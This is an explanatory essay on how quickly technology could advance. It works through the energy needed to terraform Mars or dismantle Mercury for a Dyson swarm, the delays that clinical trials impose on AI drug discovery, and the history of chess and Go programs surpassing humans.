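Terraforming means making a planet more like Earth. The usual candidate is Mars, where the air pressure is less than 1% of Earth's and the air contains almost no oxygen. Turyshev (2026) calculated in *Terraforming Mars* that an Earth-like supply of oxygen would weigh 8.2 × 10¹⁷ kg. Splitting water to get it would take at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ joules, or 380 TW for a thousand years. Rock also absorbs oxygen as the iron in it rusts, and the top 100 metres of Mars could take up about as much again. Melting the planet's ice with reflected sunlight would require mirrors with half the area of the Martian surface.

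Plants could make the oxygen without power stations. But decay uses up most of what plants release, so even vegetation as productive as Earth's could easily need 100,000 to a million years. Turyshev found no credible route to breathable open air without centuries of planetary-scale industry. He considers covered habitats far more plausible, because a low roof encloses so little air. Even a roof three metres above the entire planet would enclose only about 1/6,000 as much gas as an open atmosphere at the same pressure.

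The thousand-year figure depends on the power supply. An industry with 173,000 TW could make the oxygen in a little over two years.

Moving a planet takes much more energy. Pushing Earth 0.5% farther from the Sun would weaken its sunlight by 1% and take about 1.3 × 10³¹ joules, more than Earth receives from the Sun in two million years. Jupiter could supply this energy, so nobody would have to generate it. A small body can gain or lose energy when it swings past a planet, so by passing Jupiter and Earth in turn it can carry energy from one to the other.

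The Sun is slowly brightening and will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Korycansky calculated in *Astronomical engineering* that a body of 10¹⁹ kg, roughly 200 km across, could offset this by passing Earth about once every 6,000 years and moving it outward. Rahvar (2022), in *Gravity-Assist as a Solution to Save Earth from Global Warming*, proposed using asteroids in the same way against today's warming. At the energy per pass that Korycansky's figures imply, widening Earth's orbit by 0.5% would take more than 15,000 passes by a body of that size, so the method suits the Sun's slow brightening much better than current warming.

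### The energy that holds a planet together

To dismantle a planet, someone has to lift all of it out of its own gravity. Imagine peeling it layer by layer. When the planet has shrunk to a radius *r*, the remaining ball has the mass 4π*ρr*³/3, where *ρ* is its density. The next thin layer has the mass 4π*ρr*² d*r*, and lifting a kilogram of it to where the planet's pull no longer matters takes *G*/*r* times the mass of the ball, where *G* is the gravitational constant. Adding up all the layers from the centre to the full radius *R* gives

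*U* = ∫ (*G*/*r*) (4π*ρr*³/3) (4π*ρr*²) d*r* = 16π²*Gρ*²*R*⁵/15

Writing the density in terms of the planet's total mass *M* turns this into

*U* = 3*GM*²/5*R*

Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kg and a radius of 2,440 km, so *U* is about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in 1.3 hours, but the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about 330,000 years to deliver it. For Earth, *U* is 2.2 × 10³² joules, though the true figure is slightly higher because Earth's core is denser than its crust.

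The table applies the formula to other bodies. Its first column comes from *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026).

| Body | Lifting the first kilogram | Dismantling the whole body | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 3 MJ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ J | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 9 MJ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 1.3 hours |
| Mars | 13 MJ | 4.9 × 10³⁰ J | 3.6 hours |
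| Venus | 54 MJ | 1.6 × 10³² J | 5 days |
| Earth | 63 MJ | 2.2 × 10³² J | 7 days |
| Jupiter | 1,800 MJ | 2.1 × 10³⁶ J | 170 years |

Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes less energy than the 13 MJ needed to make a kilogram of steel. The total energy needed to take a planet apart is enormous only because a planet has so much mass.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

The best-known plan for dismantling a planet comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines whether a civilisation like ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that launching small probes would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. To collect that energy, they proposed a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The swarm would be made from Mercury, which is rich in metal, close to the Sun and fairly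 easy to lift material from. The first collectors would power the mining of material for more.

1. Machines on Mercury build one square kilometre of solar panels and start mining.
2. Electromagnetic catapults, called mass drivers, throw the mined material into space.
3. Factories turn it into collectors, mostly thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines, and put them into orbit around the Sun.
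4. The collectors beam their power back to Mercury, where it launches more material.

They assumed that a third of the sunlight striking a collector would reach Mercury as usable power and that a tenth of this power would go into launching material. The rest would go into refining or be lost. They also assumed that half of the planet would be usable and that turning material into collectors in the right orbits would take five years. On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it leaving in the final four years.

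The five-year delay accounts for almost all of that time. Near Mercury's orbit, sunlight delivers about 9,200 watts per square metre, of which about 300 would go into launching material. A square metre of collector weighs about 4 kg and takes 8 kg of rock to make, and launching that rock takes about 70 MJ. A square metre of existing collector supplies that much energy in less than three days, but the factory then takes five years to turn the rock into new collector.

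The formula for delayed growth from the previous section, *g* = *a* e^(−*gτ*), shows how much each assumption matters. With these figures, the swarm settles into doubling about every eight months. If the share of energy that goes into launching were ten times smaller, it would double every 13 months. If processing took one year instead of five, it would double every ten weeks. For most of the project, uncertainty about the speed of the factories therefore matters much more than uncertainty about launch efficiency.

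#### Machines that copy themselves

The plan needs machinery that can build more of itself on Mercury, including drills, refineries and the robots that repair them. Armstrong and Sandberg give two reasons to think this is possible. Living things already copy themselves (an acorn is in effect a one-gram solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making acorns), and people have automated more and more kinds of work. These are good reasons to believe such machines can exist, but weaker reasons to believe the five-year timescale, since an oak needs Earth's air, water and soil.

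*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), a more cautious proposal, also starts with colonies that mine ore and make steel, aluminium and plastic. But it has astronauts supervising them closely, on the grounds that a fully robotic, independent factory was beyond the technology of the time and might come only in the very distant future. AI has improved greatly since then, which weakens the case for human supervisors, but making chips, bearings and lubricants from Mercury's rock is still difficult.

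One way round this is to make the satellites little more than mirrors and keep most of the technology on Mars, on Earth or in orbit around Earth, as described in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021). In its plan, construction takes about fifty years, and the project mostly supplies itself after the first decade or so. Engineers could upgrade the equipment on the planets without replacing the mirrors.

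#### Heat and the last four years

In the final phase, Mercury would have to lose most of its mass in four years. Roughly 30 kg would have to be launched per second from each square metre of its surface, so the ground and any machines on it would sink by about half a kilometre a day. It is very hard to imagine mass drivers working under these conditions.

They would probably have melted already. Some of the energy used on Mercury turns into heat, and a planet in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay in reply to the plan, calculates that if the Sun's entire output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 °C to radiate it away. No known material has a melting point above about 3,700 °C, and the planet's iron and rock melt at around 1,700 °C.

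*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* then reverses the calculation, starting from a temperature the equipment can survive and working out how long the job would take. If half the energy lifts material and the other half becomes heat, dismantling the planet takes over 13,000 years at 730 °C, about 850 years at 1,700 °C and about 50 years at 3,700 °C. Heat would start to limit the swarm's growth after about two decades.

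Armstrong and Sandberg mentioned that cooling the core might be a problem, but their timetable doesn't include any limit on heat. The objection is strong, and it makes 31 years for the whole planet implausible. Storing the heat inside Mercury wouldn't help, since the Sun's full output would warm the entire planet by more than a degree a second. Factories could refine the material in orbit, where they have room for large radiators, but launching it would still produce heat. The essay suggests throwing rock only a few hundred metres up, where a passing satellite would scoop it up and carry away most of the heat from the collision, but nobody has shown that the satellite would survive.

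#### A swarm without a dismantled planet

The heat limit is a much smaller problem for the swarm than for the plan for Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg started with half of Mercury rather than with how much material the collectors need. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, that gave a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which they called ample. But they thought the most likely design was a much thinner film, about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts.

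Iron film that thin weighs 8 grams per square metre. Enough to surround the Sun would weigh 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg, a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Lifting that much with the surface at 1,700 °C would take less than a year and a half, again assuming that half the energy became heat. Struts and engines might make the swarm ten times as heavy, and lifting it would then take about 14 years.

The material could also come from the asteroid belt, which contains about seven times the mass of the bare film. Asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome, and because they are spread out, they can radiate heat from many surfaces. Sunlight there is nearly fifty times weaker than at Mercury, so the miners might want power beamed from collectors closer to the Sun.

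Harry calculates that a partial swarm made from 0.7% of Mercury could collect 1% of the Sun's output, even with half-millimetre foil. That much power is almost 200 billion times what humanity uses now. It is far more than anyone could use on Earth, though computers in space could use it.

Someone would have to steer the swarm for as long as it existed. *Dust to Dust* (2026) explains that the collectors need orbits tilted at every angle to catch light going in every direction, and that such orbits cross. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, left unguided on random orbits, would destroy itself within a year or so. His estimate falls to a few days when he includes the further collisions caused by fragments. Carefully arranged orbits avoid this at first, but the pull of the planets and the pressure of sunlight gradually disturb them,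 so Harry doubts that anyone could maintain a large swarm for very long periods. For a project of a few decades, the problem is traffic control, and good software would help a lot.

### How long the doublings would take

Going from the 20 TW humanity uses to the Sun's whole output means multiplying power use by 1.9 × 10¹³, or doubling it 44 times. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

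| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-copying probe | 22,000 years |
| 35 years | growth of 2% a year | 1,500 years |
| 5 years | one processing cycle in the Mercury plan | 220 years |
| 1 year | Binder's automated economy | 44 years |
| 16 days | Binder's minimal solar grid | just under 2 years |

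Freitas's probe is slow mainly because collecting its fusion fuel takes a long time. Its doubling time is more than 10,000 times that of Binder's solar grid, and both designs are compatible with physics. A forecast that a swarm will take "decades" therefore depends on a guess about the doubling time, even if its author doesn't mention it.

The size of the starting industry matters much less. An industry a thousand times smaller would need only ten more doublings, which would add a decade at one year per doubling.

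Only about 13 of the 44 doublings could happen on Earth, because after that many humanity would be using as much power as all the sunlight reaching the planet. Industry would have to start moving into space earlier, since people would hardly accept so much extra heat. The remaining 31 doublings depend on how fast industry can grow in space, where the 16-day figure may not apply.

Binder designed his grid for Earth. Its solar film is mostly plastic made from oil and gas, while Mercury is mostly metal and rock. The grid's supply chain delivers parts within days, but freight between planets usually takes months. On Earth, the grid could also draw on a huge existing industry for robots and chips, while a colony would have to import robots and chips or build factories to make them.

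Space has some advantages too. A panel near Mercury's orbit receives about 45 times as much sunlight as the average for a sunny place on Earth, because it is closer to the Sun and has no night or weather. It also needs no batteries. If the first 13 doublings took 16 days each and the rest, in space, took a year each, the whole process would last about 32 years. If each doubling in space took five years, it would last about 155. Nobody has yet designed a space industry in enough detail to say which figure is closer to the truth.

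### What exploratory engineering has got right and wrong

The plan for Mercury is exploratory engineering, and its weak points are fairly typical of that method. Epoch AI cites the British writer Arthur C. Clarke's work on communication satellites as a success. About 19 years before such satellites existed, Clarke worked out that three of them in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and television to almost the whole world. He was right about the orbit and the coverage, but he imagined the satellites as crewed space stations because he didn't foresee electronics that could run for years without repairs.

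Nobody has yet built a self-replicating factory on the Moon like the one NASA designed in 1980, which Armstrong and Sandberg cited in 2013 as something that future generations would surely surpass. This could be because there wasn't enough money, a reason to build it, or robots good enough to run it, so it doesn't show that the design breaks any law of physics.

The method has a decent record on what is possible and a poor one on dates. It can also get the physics wrong when a design leaves something out, as the Mercury plan did with waste heat. That plan was specific enough that a critic could find the mistake with one formula and a few published numbers. The general claim that self-copying industry could collect a large share of the Sun's output holds up best, because it does not depend on any one planet, material or launcher.

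### How much intelligence the project needs

Two people drew up the outline without superhuman help, and most of the remaining work is ordinary engineering, though there is a vast amount of it. Somebody would have to design the mines, refineries, launchers and radiators, test them on site, and decide at each stage how many of each machine to build. AGI could probably do this if millions of copies worked on it, since every part of the job resembles something human engineers already do. It would also need robots that can work on Mercury.

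Greater intelligence would help most by shortening the doubling time, because even a modest saving on each of 44 successive doublings adds up to years. The five years of processing in the Mercury plan are a cautious estimate, and a much better engineer might do the same work in one. A superintelligence might also find a lighter collector design, or a way to make chips from materials found on Mercury.

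Some of the waiting would remain. The first machines would need months to reach Mercury, and the engineers would learn what breaks there only after the machines arrived. A superintelligence could send several designs at once to avoid losing a year to each failure, but it would still have to wait for the results. It would also have to keep its launchers below their melting point. Using up all of Mercury, rather than just the small part that a swarm needs, would probably take centuries.

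## Developing a new drug

Engineers on Mercury would have to wait for test results, and drug developers already spend most of their time doing so. Nobody can reliably calculate what a new molecule will do in a human body, so companies have to test it in people. Medicine is therefore a good test case for how much faster invention becomes when only the thinking speeds up.

### From a target to an approved drug

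A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to help cause a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then improve the compound using tests on cells and animals. Trials in people follow in three phases. The review article *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives the discovery time in the table. The other figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

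| Stage | What it tests | Time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | whether a compound acts on the target | 4 to 5 years | few |
| Phase 1 | safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | several months | 70% |
| Phase 2 | signs of a benefit, in up to several hundred patients | several months to 2 years | 33% |
| Phase 3 | benefit over existing treatment, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

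On these figures, only 6 or 7% of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts the share that regulators approve at around 12% and says this has changed little in decades. More than half of the failures in the two later phases happen because the drug doesn't work well enough.

The phases add up to six or seven years at most, but clinical development as a whole took ten years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months. The figures come from the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), which also reports that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. A company could therefore save a good deal of time by deciding sooner and recruiting faster, without knowing any more biology.

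### What faster thinking saves

Suppose AI can speed up a share *p* of a project's time by a factor *s*, while the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its old duration, so the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors help little if part of a program has to run step by step.

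If thinking takes four of a project's ten years, *p* is 0.4. Thinking ten times as fast shortens the project to 6.4 years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only about five months more, for a total of six years and a speed-up of 1.67 times.

Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One AI system searched patient data and scientific papers for a target, and another generated molecules to fit it. Discovery took about 18 months instead of four to five years. If ten years of trials follow, the whole path shrinks from about 14.5 years to 11.5, making it 1.26 times as fast. Instant discovery would raise that to only 1.45, because the trials would still take ten years.

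### What the formula leaves out

The formula is correct for a project with a fixed list of tasks, but better thinking can also change the list.

AI might help most by reducing failures, which account for about 75% of drug development costs, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. By the FDA's figures, about one in 15 drugs that enter trials passes them all. If researchers chose targets well enough to double the pass rates in Phases 2 and 3, about one in four would pass. Each trial would still take as long, but the same number of candidates would yield four times as many drugs.

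Simulation could replace some experiments. KSL describes virtual trials that take a month or less, in which software models how patients would respond to a drug. One company, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were right. For example, it correctly predicted the failure of a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy that the company's chief executive had expected to earn $5 billion a year. But it wrongly predicted success for another Novartis drug, against heart disease. Coin flips would get at least five of six right about one time in nine, so the result is promising but far from enough to justify skipping real trials.

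Companies can also run more trials at once. A hundred drugs that each take ten years to develop can all arrive after ten years. This doesn't get the first drug to patients any sooner, but it gives them more new drugs in the same time. The supply of patients limits how many trials can run at once, since companies already need more than a year to fill a trial.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

By October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. Its status as an AI drug is disputed because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Nearly all the evidence on AI drugs so far comes from the first two phases of clinical trials.

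A Boston Consulting Group analysis, described by ProMarket, followed about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of 24 had passed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with a historical industry rate of 40 to 65%. In Phase 2, the success rate was only about 40%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives the same rate and mentions just ten completed trials, so one different outcome would shift the result by about ten percentage points.

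*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a newer comparison among small companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of their AI-enabled drugs passed Phase 1, a far higher share than at similar companies that didn't use AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs had got through Phase 3 to judge. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase 2 result more favorable to AI, 45% against 29% for the whole industry. Roland's comparison is fairer because it compares small companies with each other.

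A plausible explanation for this pattern is that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps against the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at producing molecules with good drug properties but can't yet identify which targets matter. Even the lead in Phase 1 may not be entirely due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the objection that most AI projects chose well-studied targets, where safety problems were already less likely. Roland's data don't rule this out, since most of the companies used AI to design a molecule for a known target.

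Individual drugs have had mixed results. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics developed with the help of AI, never got beyond an early trial. In a Phase 2 trial of rentosertib with 71 patients in China, higher doses brought larger improvements in lung capacity. But rentosertib first entered human trials in 2021, and more than five years later it was still not approved in the United States.

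These results provide little evidence about the AI of 2026, because a drug that finishes Phase 2 now was usually designed with software that is several years old, and trials of drugs designed by today's systems have hardly begun.

#### Research groups made of AI agents

Researchers at Stanford University have built a "virtual biotech" in which thousands of AI agents divide up the work of a drug company. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that the agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in under a week, which would have taken human teams years. They found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if the gene they targeted was active mainly in one type of cell and behaved like an on-off switch. If that held for new drugs, an approval rate of 10% would rise to about 15%. But the agents found the pattern in old trials, and such patterns often weaken in new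 ones.

The virtual biotech has no physical laboratory, and its creators say that people still have to test its findings in experiments. A laboratory run entirely by robots could work day and night and try many compounds at once, but the cells in it would not grow any faster.

### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Amodei builds his argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* around this kind of limit. He compares adding intelligence to adding pilots to an air force, which helps little once there are no more planes to fly. He names five limiting factors and gives examples of each.

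- The speed of the outside world. Animals and chemical reactions take the time they take, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
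- People. Laws, habits and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work.
- The laws of physics. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Of these limits, only the laws of physics are absolute. An AI might get around the slowness of animal experiments, for example, by inventing a test on cells that replaces them.

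Amodei thinks that returns to intelligence are high in biology. He imagines millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, that design and direct experiments as well as analyse data. In his estimate, more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists now use to edit genes. They had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

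He guesses that AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, so the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that a smarter reader of the existing literature could have saved decades. The point about repeat discoverers is weaker evidence, because a first success also brings money, staff and better equipment.

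Amodei expects clinical trials to get shorter, because much of their length comes from measuring drugs that barely work. Stronger drugs do need smaller trials, since the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A drug with three times the effect needs a ninth of the patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he considers about a year per drug realistic. But those vaccines could be tested quickly because many people were about to catch the infection. A trial of a drug against Alzheimer's disease has to last until untreated patients would have got worse, no matter how few patients it needs.

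This problem is most extreme for drugs against ageing, because results could take decades. Amodei thinks the most important requirement may be a reliable measurement that shows early whether a drug slows ageing. Insilico tried something like this with rentosertib. Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows* reports that the drug lowered the biological age of 43 patients according to six "ageing clocks", programs that estimate from body measurements how fast someone is ageing. Scientists still disagree about how informative these clocks are, and a drug could improve the reading without lengthening anyone's life.

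### Whether he allows too little or too much

Several readers who discussed Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong found it far too cautious. One objected that he gives no reason why AI should stay only slightly above the best humans for a decade. Such AI could put more thought into a single bottleneck than all of civilisation has put into any subject, so it is hard to be confident that there is no way around it. Another argued that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. This is plausible where manual work causes the delay, but not where the delay is biological, as when researchers must wait for a mouse to age.

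*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a more systematic case for fast progress. They calculate that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort. They raise this to ten-thousandfold to allow for slow experiments, and expect AI to exceed that by a wide margin. They add that some fields could advance quickly while others, such as drug development, lag behind. The argument is good for average progress across fields, but it gives little reason to expect new drugs sooner. Its weak point is the tenfold allowance, which depends on more thinking making up for missing experiments. Where it can't, Amdahl's formula applies, and no increase in thinking would be enough to fit a century of progress into a decade.

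The opposite worry is that something other than a lack of intelligence holds medicine back. Amodei mentions that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised it. Brian O'Dwyer, who runs clinical development at the trials company IQVIA, wrote in Applied Clinical Trials that the way companies carry out their trials now limits productivity more than scientific capability does. IQVIA has a commercial interest in this view because it sells help with running trials, but the long gaps between trials support it.

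The historical record also supports the sceptics. Biologists have learned an enormous amount since 1950, yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold after inflation. That would be hard to explain if lack of knowledge were the only obstacle. The number has fallen partly because new drugs have to beat effective existing ones and regulators now demand more evidence. Cleverer researchers would still face both problems, but they would waste less money if they chose much better drug targets.

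### Buildings and spacecraft

New building and space technology also needs experiments, but engineers can usually rely on them less because they can calculate how a steel frame will bend or where a rocket will fly much more accurately than anyone can predict a drug's effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse name materials science and robotics among the fields where good simulations could often replace physical tests. Engineers also don't have to recruit patients, and a prototype that fails in an empty desert costs only money, so they can test ten designs at once and push each until it breaks.

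Durability tests are harder to speed up. To check whether Binder's solar film and battery catalyst would last a year, engineers could expose them to harsher conditions that wear them out faster. As with the ageing clocks, they would then have to check whether the quick test predicts how long the materials last in normal use.

Molecular nanotechnology would probably be the most like drug development, because its designers would also work with molecules whose behaviour is hard to calculate. But many of their experiments might take seconds, and a failed one would harm nobody. An AI that learned from each attempt could go through more rounds of trial and error in a day than a drug company does in decades.

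## Chess and Go, where machines passed humans years ago

Trial and error is about as easy in board games as it can be, because a computer can play a whole game of chess in seconds and the rules determine who won. Programs also overtook the best human players long enough ago that we can see what happened afterwards.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's can expect an average score per game of

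*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two equal players each expect 0.5, and a lead of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64. With a lead of 800 rating points, 10^(−800/400) is 1/100, so *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player would score about one point in a hundred games, for example by drawing two.

A beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating of any human. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, was rated about 3650 in November 2026. By the rating formula, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 1.2 points in a hundred games against it.

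This comparison is rough because only the difference between two ratings means anything, as lecture notes from the University at Buffalo explain, and testers rate programs almost entirely on games against other programs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the previous version, Stockfish 18, at 4093 for one form of chess with shuffled starting positions but 3829 for another.

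Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other, and every 400 points represent a tenfold increase in strength. A player rated 3650 is therefore about 13 million times as strong as a beginner rated 800. Nobody could observe that ratio directly, because the beginner would never score, so it is calculated by multiplying many smaller ratios.

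This has led people to draw opposite conclusions from the same history. In a series of blog posts, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, noted that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, and took this as a sign of diminishing returns. Its *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports some readers' objection that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better, a difficulty that affects most measures of AI progress.

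### Crossing the human range

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that the distance between a dull person and a genius is small on the scale of possible minds, so AI might cross it quickly. Chess is a good test of this because its records go back a long way. Most of the milestones below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

| Year | Program | Rating | Level |
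|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program, the first to play complete games | about 800 | human beginner |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | uncertain | beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match |
| 2006 | Rybka | 2902 | above every human rating before or since |
| 2020 | the best program | 3558 | about 680 points above Carlsen's peak |

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, gaining roughly 43 rating points a year. They gained about 47 a year over the next 14 years, so progress continued at a similar pace past human level. The early figures are weak because the 1957 rating comes from a book that gives no source, but an error of a few hundred points wouldn't change the fact that the climb took decades. The human range is also wide on this scale, with about 2,100 points between a beginner and Magnus Carlsen, compared with fewer than 800 between Carlsen and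 the chess program Stockfish.

Once researchers had the right method, a single program could cross the same range in hours. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself on thousands of specialised chips. After four hours, it had reached the level of the Stockfish of the time, which was far stronger than any human.

Go programs improved slowly for decades and then quickly. The first program able to play a full game dates from 1968. In 2014, the program Crazy Stone still needed a head start of four stones, or several free moves, to beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one with no head start. In January 2018, the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, a leading professional, and won. In under four years, the best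 programs had gone from four stones behind a professional to two stones ahead of one.

Bostrom's idea therefore fits a new method or a single training run much better than the history of a whole field. Anyone who applies it to AI in general has to say which of the two they mean.

Human players have also got better by studying the programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that Go players improved by moving away from traditional strategies after AlphaGo. But learning from programs hasn't let people catch up with them, and using one during a game may not be enough either. In 2014 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish with the help of an older version of Rybka, and lost 1.5 to 0.5. These games are weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that good tools will keep people close to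 the machines, at least when the tool is weaker than the opponent.

### How far the best programs are from perfect play

Checkers has a known limit on how well it can be played. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program Chinook can no longer lose. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had lost only a handful of games in four decades, so he was already close to perfect.

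Chess is far too large for such a proof, but computers have worked out every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Some wins take more than 500 moves. The resulting tables also let people catch programs' mistakes. Stockfish lost a cup final in 2019 after blundering in a seven-piece position that it could have drawn.

For the full game, the best clue is how often strong players draw. The vast majority of games between programs end that way, and so do most games of correspondence chess, in which people may use computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*. Suppose that perfect play leads to a draw, and that a program loses a share *L* of its games against a perfect opponent and draws the rest. The program scores (1 − *L*)/2 per game and the opponent (1 + *L*)/2, so the perfect player's lead in Elo points is

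*d* = 400 log₁₀((1 + *L*)/(1 − *L*))

If the program loses one game in ten and draws the rest, the perfect player is 35 points ahead, and if it loses half, the lead is 191 points. The Stockfish of 2026 is unlikely to lose more than half of its long games from the normal starting position, so perfect play is probably less than 200 points above it. The gap between Stockfish and Carlsen is four times that 200 points.

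But this is a guess, since two similar programs may draw only because neither detects the other's mistakes. In 2017, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and lost none, by evaluating positions in a very different way. But the other 72 games were draws, so the result corresponds to a lead of only 100 rating points.

Stockfish's recent progress also suggests that little room for improvement is left. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a small independent test, compares versions of Stockfish at several speeds. With a minute per side plus a little extra for each move, Stockfish gained 209 points in the four years to September 2020, then 139 in the next five and a half. Newer versions gain less when both sides have longer to think. The gain from version 8 to version 18 was 521 points with eight seconds per side, and 356 with two minutes and 24 seconds.

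In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, writes that he thinks no player or program will ever exceed an Elo rating of about 4000. But ratings depend on the list, and 16 programs are already rated above 4000 on one that Banks posted for games with shuffled starting positions.

The usual rules of Go don't allow draws, so handicap stones are a better measure there. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. If they were right, Fine Art's win after giving its opponent two stones means programs have closed at least half the gap between professionals and perfect play. But the guess is weak evidence, because the professionals who made it had never seen play much better than their own.

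### When the game runs out of room

In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. The game is too simple to show the difference in their intelligence. Chess between top programs has begun to have the same problem. When two copies of Stockfish play from a position it rates as even, they almost always draw.

The programs keep improving, but only a harder test shows it. Stockfish's developers start test games from openings that already favour one side (*UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*) and play each opening twice with the colours swapped. In tests against version 18, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points and won more than three times as many of these pairs as it lost.

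A program has also improved if it plays as well as before in a tenth of the time, even if its results in slow games stay the same. Stockfish 18 outplays every human even on old or cheap computers.

A perfect player also may not be the best at beating imperfect ones, because perfect play only guarantees the best result against an opponent who makes no mistakes. To beat a human, a player has to choose, among the moves that are good enough, the one the human is likely to answer badly. Players could keep improving at this long after they had stopped making mistakes.

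### Winning without a rook

In odds games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. These games are one of the few ways to measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. Most of the recent results come from Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero and about as strong as Stockfish.

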